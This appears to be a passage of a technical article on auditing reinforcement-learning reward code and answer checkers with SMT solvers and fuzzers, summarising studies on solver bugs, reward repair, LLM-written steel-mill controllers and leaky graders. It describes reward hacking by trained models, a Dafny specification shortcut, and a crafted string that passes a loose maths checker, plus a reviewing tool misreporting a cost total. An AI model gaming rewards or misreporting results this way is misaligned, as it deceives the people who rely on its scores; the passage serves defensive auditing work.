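Solvers have bugs too, and researchers look for them by generating many formulas and comparing the answers of different solvers. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) reports a year of such tests on Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. The developers confirmed 819 distinct bugs, 489 of them in the solvers' default modes. The tests found 184 soundness bugs, which make a solver return sat instead of unsat or the reverse. The bugs affected most theories, including nonlinear and floating-point arithmetic.

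*BanditFuzz*, by Scott, Mora and Ganesh, reports about 1,600 floating-point formulas on which Z3, CVC4, MathSAT and Colibri gave inconsistent answers. It notes that many of these formulas may trigger the same bug.

More recent results are better, though bugs remain. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) generated about ten million formulas and reported 45 bugs in Z3 and cvc5: 35 crashes, six invalid witnesses and only four soundness bugs. The developers confirmed 43 of them. Three of the Z3 bugs had gone unnoticed for more than six years, but most of the 45 existed only in development versions.

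Unusual solver settings can also cause errors. *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026) reports 6,661 runs with wrong witnesses during a search for faster settings. These runs clustered around a few combinations of options. The safest choice for a final result is therefore a released version of the solver with its default options.

These counts don't measure how likely a particular unsat answer is to be wrong, because the researchers chose formulas likely to expose bugs. Of Sun and colleagues' ten million formulas, 727 triggered a bug. For a typical reward, a mistake in the ranges or stubs is probably a much greater risk than a solver bug.

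Checking a bound with a second solver usually takes only one more run, so it is worth doing for every bound that someone will rely on. The second solver should have a separate code base, which rules out pairing Z3 with Z3-alpha. If one solver returns sat and the other returns unsat, Sun and colleagues evaluate the formula on the witness from the sat result. If the formula is true, the unsat result was wrong. If both solvers return unsat, a solver bug becomes unlikely, but a mistake in the formula would still affect both results.

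Some solvers can also write down a proof that a much simpler program can check. For linear arithmetic, such a proof can be very short. Consider the original lifting reward on the path with contact and h above 0.3, where the solver has to show that the score cannot exceed 26. The proof lists the inequalities it uses and a multiplier for each:

| Inequality | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| −d + 20h + 6 − 26 > 0 | 1 |
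| d ≥ 0 | 1 |
| 1 − h ≥ 0 | 20 |

Multiplying the inequalities by the solver's multipliers and adding the results gives 0 > 0, which is impossible. Anyone can check this without knowing how the solver found the multipliers. But proofs about floating-point circuits can be very large, and solvers can't produce proofs for every theory. A checkable proof is worth the effort if no second solver finishes, or if someone has to rely on the bound without trusting the solver, for example before the policy controls a robot near people.

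### Repairing the lifting reward

We can now repair the lifting reward and check the result. The new version gives the lifting bonus only with contact, stops increasing it at 0.3 m, and removes the extra 5 points:

```python
def lifting_reward(d, h, c):
    r = -d
    if c:
        r = r + 1
    if c and h > 0.1:
        r = r + 20 * min(h, 0.3)
    return r
```

| Query | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
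| Highest score | 26 | 7 |
| Highest score without contact | 25 | 0 |
| c false and r above 0 | sat | unsat |
| Score of the intended state | 7 | 7 |

The code returns 7 at d = 0 and h = 0.3 with contact, and the query r > 7 is unsat, so 7 is the maximum. This also holds in single and double precision, because 20 × 0.3 rounds to exactly 6 in both.

*ORSMT* (2026) separates these checks in the same way for optimization problems. In one example, its checks certified 34 as the lowest cost of assigning five companies to five stores. A reviewing tool rejected the solution and proposed another. It gave the total cost of its alternative as 34 too, but the costs it listed add up to 37.

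The unsat answers aren't vacuous, because "c false" is sat at every height from 0 to 1 m without the condition on r. The proofs that r never exceeds 0 without contact and that r never exceeds 7 both use only d ≥ 0, so both bounds still hold if the simulator launches the object above 1 m. The repair doesn't change the score of any state with contact at or below 0.3 m.

However, the proof doesn't cover how the simulator sets c. If c comes from a force sensor that responds to any contact, a closed gripper might set it by pressing its own fingers together. If the object then flies past at 0.5 m while the closed gripper is half a metre away, the state scores 6.5, almost as much as a proper lift.

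Even if the flag responds only to the object, a gripper can touch the object without grasping it. A gripper that bats the object upwards or pushes it against a wall can earn 7 points during contact. To look for such states, we can add an input for each finger, set c to true if either finger touches the object, and ask for a score of 7 with only one finger touching. The query is sat. Requiring both fingers to touch would remove this case, although two fingers can also touch an object without holding it securely.

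The agent can also still lift the object too high. With contact and d = 0, every height from 0.3 to 1 m scores 7, so the agent no longer gains by going higher but has no reason to stop at 0.3 m. If the exact height matters, the reward needs a penalty for overshooting. The proof also doesn't show whether an agent will learn to lift the object at all.

### What an audit report should state

Someone who wasn't involved should be able to repeat the audit and see which claims depend on which assumptions. For the repaired lifting reward, the report could contain these items:

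| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code | The exact version of the reward and its settings; the scalar version and how it was compared with the original |
| Inputs | d from 0 to 2 m, h from 0 to 1 m, c true or false, with the source of each range |
| Stubs and added constraints | None; otherwise the reason for each and the recorded states used to test it |
| Intent predicate | Contact and a height between 0.29 and 0.31 m |
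| Arithmetic | Real numbers, then single and double precision |
| Loops and time steps | No loops; one step |
| Tools | Solver names, versions, options, random seeds and time limits |
| Proved | r > 7 is unsat; "c false and r above 0" is unsat |
| Checks on the proofs | Constraints satisfiable on every path; planted faults found; second solver agrees |
| Witnesses | d = 0, h = 1, c true: the original code returns 7; the height violates the intent predicate; whether the simulator can reach the state |
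| Unfinished queries | None; otherwise the remaining interval from L to U and the unsolved pieces |
| Not covered | How the simulator sets c, whether the grasp is secure, the object's speed, what an agent will learn |

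## What has been tried on reward code and simulators

A brief literature search in late 2026 found no published tool or benchmark that runs symbolic execution or an optimizing solver on reward programs to find their highest scores. Such work may exist under another name. The most likely candidate is *SpecGuard* (2026), subtitled "Proving a Task Is Broken Before the Agent Cheats", but it cites work on coding agents and verified code generation, so it is probably about programming tasks rather than numerical rewards.

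There is more evidence on the code around the reward. Researchers have run these tools, or closely related ones, on simulators, controllers and the programs that grade a language model's answers.

### Symbolic execution of simulators

*Symbolic State Partitioning for Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaffari, Varshosaz and colleagues, 2024) presents SymPar, a tool that symbolically executes a simulator's step and reward functions to make learning easier. The simplest learning algorithms store a value for every state and action, so they can handle a continuous state space only after it is divided into a finite number of parts. SymPar puts two states in the same part if, for every action, the program takes the same path from both. It collects the path conditions for each action, intersects them across actions, and uses Z3 to discard combinations that no state satisfies.

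In an example from Ghaffari and colleagues' paper, a mouse moves one unit at a time in a room with coordinates from 1 to 10. Reaching the cheese at x = 10, y = 2 earns 0 points, stepping into the trap at x = 10, y = 1 loses 1,000, and any other step loses 1. For the action "up", one of the path conditions is y < 10, x = 10 and y + 1 = 2. On this path the mouse reaches the cheese from below and earns 0, the highest reward in the program. But the only state that satisfies the condition is the trap, where the episode would already have ended. A search for the maximum could return this state. Ghaffari and colleagues mention that one could add a reachability condition, but they didn't use one.

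They tested SymPar on eight small problems, which it divided into between 33 and 184 parts. The fairest comparison is on the four problems with continuous states, because there the standard method, tile coding, had about as many parts to work with. Tile coding cuts the space into equal rectangles. A third method, CAT-RL, refines its parts during learning and had the same running time as SymPar. These are the shares of training episodes that succeeded:

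| Problem | Parts (SymPar / tile coding) | SymPar | Tile coding | CAT-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 51 / 64 | 13.2% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Braking car | 81 / 81 | 89.1% | 82.0% | 34.0% |
| Mountain car | 70 / 81 | 82.2% | 59.4% | 78.7% |
| Random walk | 184 / 196 | 61.2% | 6.5% | 41.8% |

Ghaffari (2025) reports in the doctoral thesis *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning* that the success rate improved by 27 percent on average, with over 45 percent fewer parts in most cases.

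SymPar's partition doesn't grow with the size of the state space. A maze had 33 parts at both 10 by 10 and 1,000 by 1,000, because the program had the same branches. The partition can grow with the number of branches, since the paths multiply with each one and intersecting the conditions for several actions can multiply them again. SymPar also does badly when there are no branches. Cart Pole, the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, has smooth dynamics, so SymPar finds a single path and puts every state in the same part. A single path would be no problem for a reward search, which would have one expression to maximize.

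SymPar produces a path condition and a witness for every part, so adapting it to search for high-reward states would mostly require maximizing the reward on each path. It is less clear whether this would scale, because none of the eight problems is nearly as complex as the physics engines behind Isaac Lab or ManiSkill, and SymPar analyzes only one step ahead. For now, it seems safer to execute the reward symbolically and replace the engine with stubs.

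A second tool, SymSeed, uses the witnesses as starting states for training, so that the agent also encounters rare situations. Ghaffari, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it with seven learning algorithms in *Symbolic State Seeding Improves Coverage Of Reinforcement Learning*. Mixing these states with random ones sped up learning and raised success rates in every test, especially when rewards were sparse. The thesis varies the share of SymSeed states in steps of 10 percent and plots the best mixture, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

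Symbolic execution can also supply an agent's list of possible actions. Volokh and Halfond run it on a game's code to do this in *Automatic Action Space Specification for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Games*.

### Rewards that are already formulas

A solver would have much less work if people wrote rewards as formulas, and reward machines come close to this. A reward machine is a small diagram of states and transitions that tracks progress through a task, so it can reward a sequence of steps. Ordinary reward machines read labels such as "in the left office", and someone has to write the code that produces those labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces the labels with guards, which are formulas in linear real arithmetic over the simulator's raw state.

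Suppose we want to pay the lifting bonus only once per episode:

| Machine state | Guard | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| not yet lifted | h ≤ 0.3 | 0 | not yet lifted |
| not yet lifted | h > 0.3 | 5 | lifted |
| lifted | always true | 0 | lifted |

Each row of the table is already a complete path, with the guard as its path condition and a constant as its reward. The highest reward for one step is therefore the largest constant whose guard has a solution. The table also makes it easy to prove that an episode never earns more than 5 bonus points, because no transition leads back from "lifted". The version in the section on bounded model checking gave the bonus at every crossing, and its best ten-step run received it five times.

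The definition of a symbolic reward machine includes two conditions that a solver can check. Two guards that lead from the same state to different next states must never be true together, so their conjunction must be unsatisfiable. Every input must also make at least one guard true. If the top row mistakenly has `h < 0.3`, a solver searching for an input that makes no guard true will return h = 0.3.

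Krug and Neider use only linear arithmetic for simplicity, but say that any logic with decidable satisfiability and validity would work. They use the machines to train agents and don't search them for maxima. Such a search would miss the smooth part of many robot rewards, because the machines' constants can't express a term like −d exactly. When their algorithm learns a machine from experience, the machine matches only the runs seen so far, so a bound proved for it might not hold for the simulator's actual reward.

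### Auditing controllers that a language model wrote

The largest trial of a solver on reinforcement-learning code concerns controllers. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, had a language model write short Python programs that control the rolling of hot steel. At each pass, a program reads ten numbers, such as thickness, temperature and force, and decides how much to thin the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll. In form, these programs are a lot like reward code. The audit has five layers, and its median time per program was 0.05 seconds. Across 174 programs it found the following:

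| Layer | What it does | What it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax checks | Looks for 29 kinds of problem without running the code | Unguarded divisions in 45% of programs |
| Interval analysis | Computes a range for every variable | Could not confirm the limits on thinning for 55% |
| Domain rules | States 11 requirements for the next two layers to check | Nothing by itself |
| Z3 | Tries to prove the rules for all inputs in the stated ranges | Two programs that roll faster when the force rises |
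| Random tests | Runs each program on 207 inputs | 13 programs that thin a thicker slab less; 92 that never adjusted their speed |

Z3 also proved three safety rules for all 174 programs, for example that a program never rolls a slab thinner than its target. The proof assumes that each program picks only actions from its mask, the list of actions the simulator permits. Z3 showed that every reduction on that list obeys the rules, so the proof is more a check of the mask than of the programs. Only the random tests checked whether the programs pick permitted actions.

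The audit tool itself had serious faults. When its translator couldn't handle a line of code, it kept the variable's old value. As a result, Z3 "proved" for 63 programs that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction, but the proofs were about a constant that the code never returned. One of the 63 was the best program, whose reduction is 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. For another rule, the formula compared an expression with itself, so it held for all 174 programs. The corrected version held for 98, and Z3 left the other 76 to the random tests. Two more faults caused false alarms about 22 programs. Siboni and colleagues found all this because they ran the audit on a whole population, where a result like 174 out of 174 is easier to question. Someone auditing a single reward has to rely on planted faults instead.

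The best program also had a flaw that none of the 11 rules covered. In one test, it had to roll a slab down to 2 mm and had reached 5.400015 mm. The mask allowed a reduction of 3.4 mm, but 3.400015 mm remained, so the program skipped its finishing step and requested 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so nothing changed and the program repeated the same request until the episode ended. It failed this way on 5 of 42 unusual jobs. A rule requiring progress would have caught the flaw. The simplest such rule is that the program must reduce the slab by at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mask allows it.

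The reward in this study penalizes passes that exceed the mill's force or torque limit but doesn't forbid them. Over 81 test jobs, the best program exceeded a limit 13 times, compared with 4 times for a simple hand-written controller that scored much lower. This was reason to audit the reward, but nobody did. An optimizing solver is well suited to checking whether breaking a limit can earn a higher reward than respecting it.

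### Checkers that grade a language model's answers

Much current reward code takes text as input. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model answers a question and a program determines whether the answer earns a reward. The program might compare a number with the correct one, check the format of a tool call (a request to another program), or run unit tests on generated code.

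In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested how easily fuzzing finds faults in such checkers. Ray planted 11 types of fault. For example, a faulty maths checker accepts the first number anywhere in the response, a faulty tool-call checker ignores duplicate keys, and a faulty code checker accepts the expected answer as printed text when the function should have returned it. The fuzzer then generated wrong answers and gave each one to the faulty checker and to a strict one:

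| Checker | Wrong answers accepted by the faulty version | By the strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 86.9% | 0% |
| Code | 55.7% | 0% |

These rates describe Ray's planted faults and generated answers, so they don't show how common such faults are in practice. The strict version's zeros also cover only the generated answers. A trial on existing software gives a better idea of how common the faults are. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 had the correct value somewhere in the text but no properly marked final answer. Whether accepting them is a fault depends on how strict the task is meant to be. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 percent of all the responses, while math-verify could read 90 percent.

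When checks were added one at a time, requiring a marked final answer reduced the number of wrong maths answers accepted from 100 of 120 to 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest. For tool calls, checking argument values helped most, reducing the number of wrong calls accepted from 374 of 500 to 187.

Ray also tried a toy version of training, in which simple optimizers could only pick and alter ready-made answer templates. With the faulty maths checker, one optimizer reached an average reward of 0.967, but the strict checker accepted only 15.4 percent of its answers.

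In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained language models on a checker with naturally occurring faults. MBPP, a collection of small Python tasks, has about three tests per task, so many wrong programs pass. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 tests per task. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang calls this a static audit because it comes before training, although it runs the code.

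Zhang then trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks, rewarding one with the original tests and the other with the extra ones, and repeated this with five random seeds. The audit predicted well where the original tests would reward failing programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between its scores and the rewards given during training. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, about 48 percent were wrong, and some of the others failed only because of flaws in the extra tests.

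So the model was rewarded for wrong programs but showed no sign of learning to seek them. Their share was at its long-run level in the first steps and hadn't grown after 400 steps, or after 800 in a follow-up. The untrained model produced the same wrong outputs. On new tasks, the model trained on the extra tests was only 0.2 percentage points better. However, the models were small and the training runs short, and a stronger model might find errors that a small one doesn't. Such errors are common. Zhang cites a 2026 audit by Rajan of two public benchmarks, in which 25 to 28.5 percent of audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

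Other checkers have led to clearer exploitation. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), one of the maths checkers was a language model fine-tuned to check answers. After about 450 training iterations, its rewards rose far above those of an independent judge. A rule-based checker stayed stable in the same experiment. That is encouraging for rule-based code, but the checker most in need of an audit was a neural network too large for a solver to handle.

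Code can pass formal verification and earn a reward without doing the intended task. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) rewarded a model for code that passed the verifier of Dafny, a programming language in which each function can carry a formal specification. In one task, the specification contained a helper function that computed the required area. The model wrote code that called the helper and returned its result, and it received the full reward. The proof was correct, but the specification allowed the shortcut. A solver can find this kind of shortcut only if someone first states that calling the helper doesn't count.

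### Could a string solver search these checkers?

Nobody appears to have published such a search, so what follows is inference. Z3 and cvc5 have a theory of strings, in which an unknown can be a piece of text. Formulas can join strings, compare their lengths, search for a substring, or require a match with a regular expression (a pattern for text). This is enough for the loosest maths checker:

```python
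def check(response):
    numbers = re.findall(r"\d+", response)
    return bool(numbers) and numbers[0] == "12"
```

To find a response that passes with the wrong final answer, we ask for strings a and b with these properties:

```text
response = a + "12" + b
a contains no digit
b does not start with a digit
response ends with "Final answer: 15"
```

One solution is "12 Final answer: 15", and the code accepts it.

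The difficulty is translating the Python code into a formula, because a regular expression in a formula only determines whether a string matches, while the Python code uses the first match. The two lines about digits encode the first match by hand. Without the second line, the solver could return "120 Final answer: 15", which the real code rejects because it reads the number as 120. Python's `\d` also matches digits from other scripts, so a proof that considers only 0 to 9 would miss some responses. More elaborate patterns, such as ones that refer back to earlier text, have no direct equivalent in the theory.

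Ray's other faults would need very different amounts of work:

| Fault in the checker | What a solver would need |
|---|---|
| Accepts a number close to the right one | Ordinary arithmetic on the extracted number |
| Ignores the values in a tool call | One unknown for each field |
| Overlooks duplicate keys | The raw text and a model of the parser |
| Runs only the visible tests | A reference program |
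| Accepts printed text as the result | A model of how the checker captures output |

Parsers are especially hard for symbolic execution because they loop over the text and branch at almost every character. Starting from the parsed fields avoids this problem, but the duplicate keys are gone by then. The solver could instead fill in the values of a template with two equal keys, but writing that template requires already knowing about the fault.

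Solvers look more promising for strengthening weak test suites. A solver can compare a given program with a reference solution, though it can't search through all possible programs. Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers, and the tests are (1, 2), (3, 5) and (0, 4). A program that always returns the second number passes all three. The solver can find an input where this program and the reference differ, such as (1, 0), which can become a fourth test. This is the same query used to compare two versions of a reward. This method depends on a correct reference, and Zhang notes that even MBPP+ has had wrong reference solutions.

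### Where a solver should beat a fuzzer

No published study seems to have run a solver and a fuzzer on the same reward code. The nearest measurements are on other code or on one method alone:

| Situation | Better choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The fault accepts a large share of wrong answers | Fuzzer | Measured for the fuzzer alone, by Ray |
| Someone needs a proof for all inputs | Solver | Measured on controllers, by Siboni and colleagues |
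| The fault needs an exact combination of numbers | Solver | Inferred, with some support from the controllers |
| The reward parses text or calls a large library | Fuzzer | Inferred |
| The reward contains a neural network | Fuzzer | Inferred |

In Ray's experiment, a search that used only the rewards found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials for maths and 98 of 100 for tool calls. Drawing wrong answers at random would do about as well. If a checker accepts 83 percent of wrong answers, at least one of two random draws will be accepted 97 percent of the time. A solver adds nothing when exploits are this common, but it should help find faults that few inputs trigger, since random draws rarely hit them.

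The work on steel controllers comes closest to comparing Z3 with random tests on narrow faults. Z3 found two programs that break the rule about force and speed. The random tests recorded no violation of that rule, but they may have skipped the programs that Z3 had already settled. They also missed the best program's jump between 7.00 and 7.05 mm. That program's finishing step runs only when the remaining thickness is exactly what the mask allows, which almost never happens with a random thickness. A solver can in principle handle such equalities easily, but Z3 missed the jump too, first because of the faulty translation and then because the corrected translator couldn't handle the mask.

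For a numerical reward with a dozen inputs, it therefore makes sense to fuzz for a few minutes, then use a solver to find narrow faults and produce proofs. For a text checker, it is better to start by fuzzing it against a stricter version and use a solver only for the numerical comparison at the end.

A direct test would not be hard to set up. It could plant faults in a few dozen open-source robot rewards, affecting anything from half of all states to one in a billion, and give a solver and a fuzzer the same computing time to find them. It should also count how often the translation fails or produces a false proof, because the steel study suggests that this may matter more than the solver's speed.
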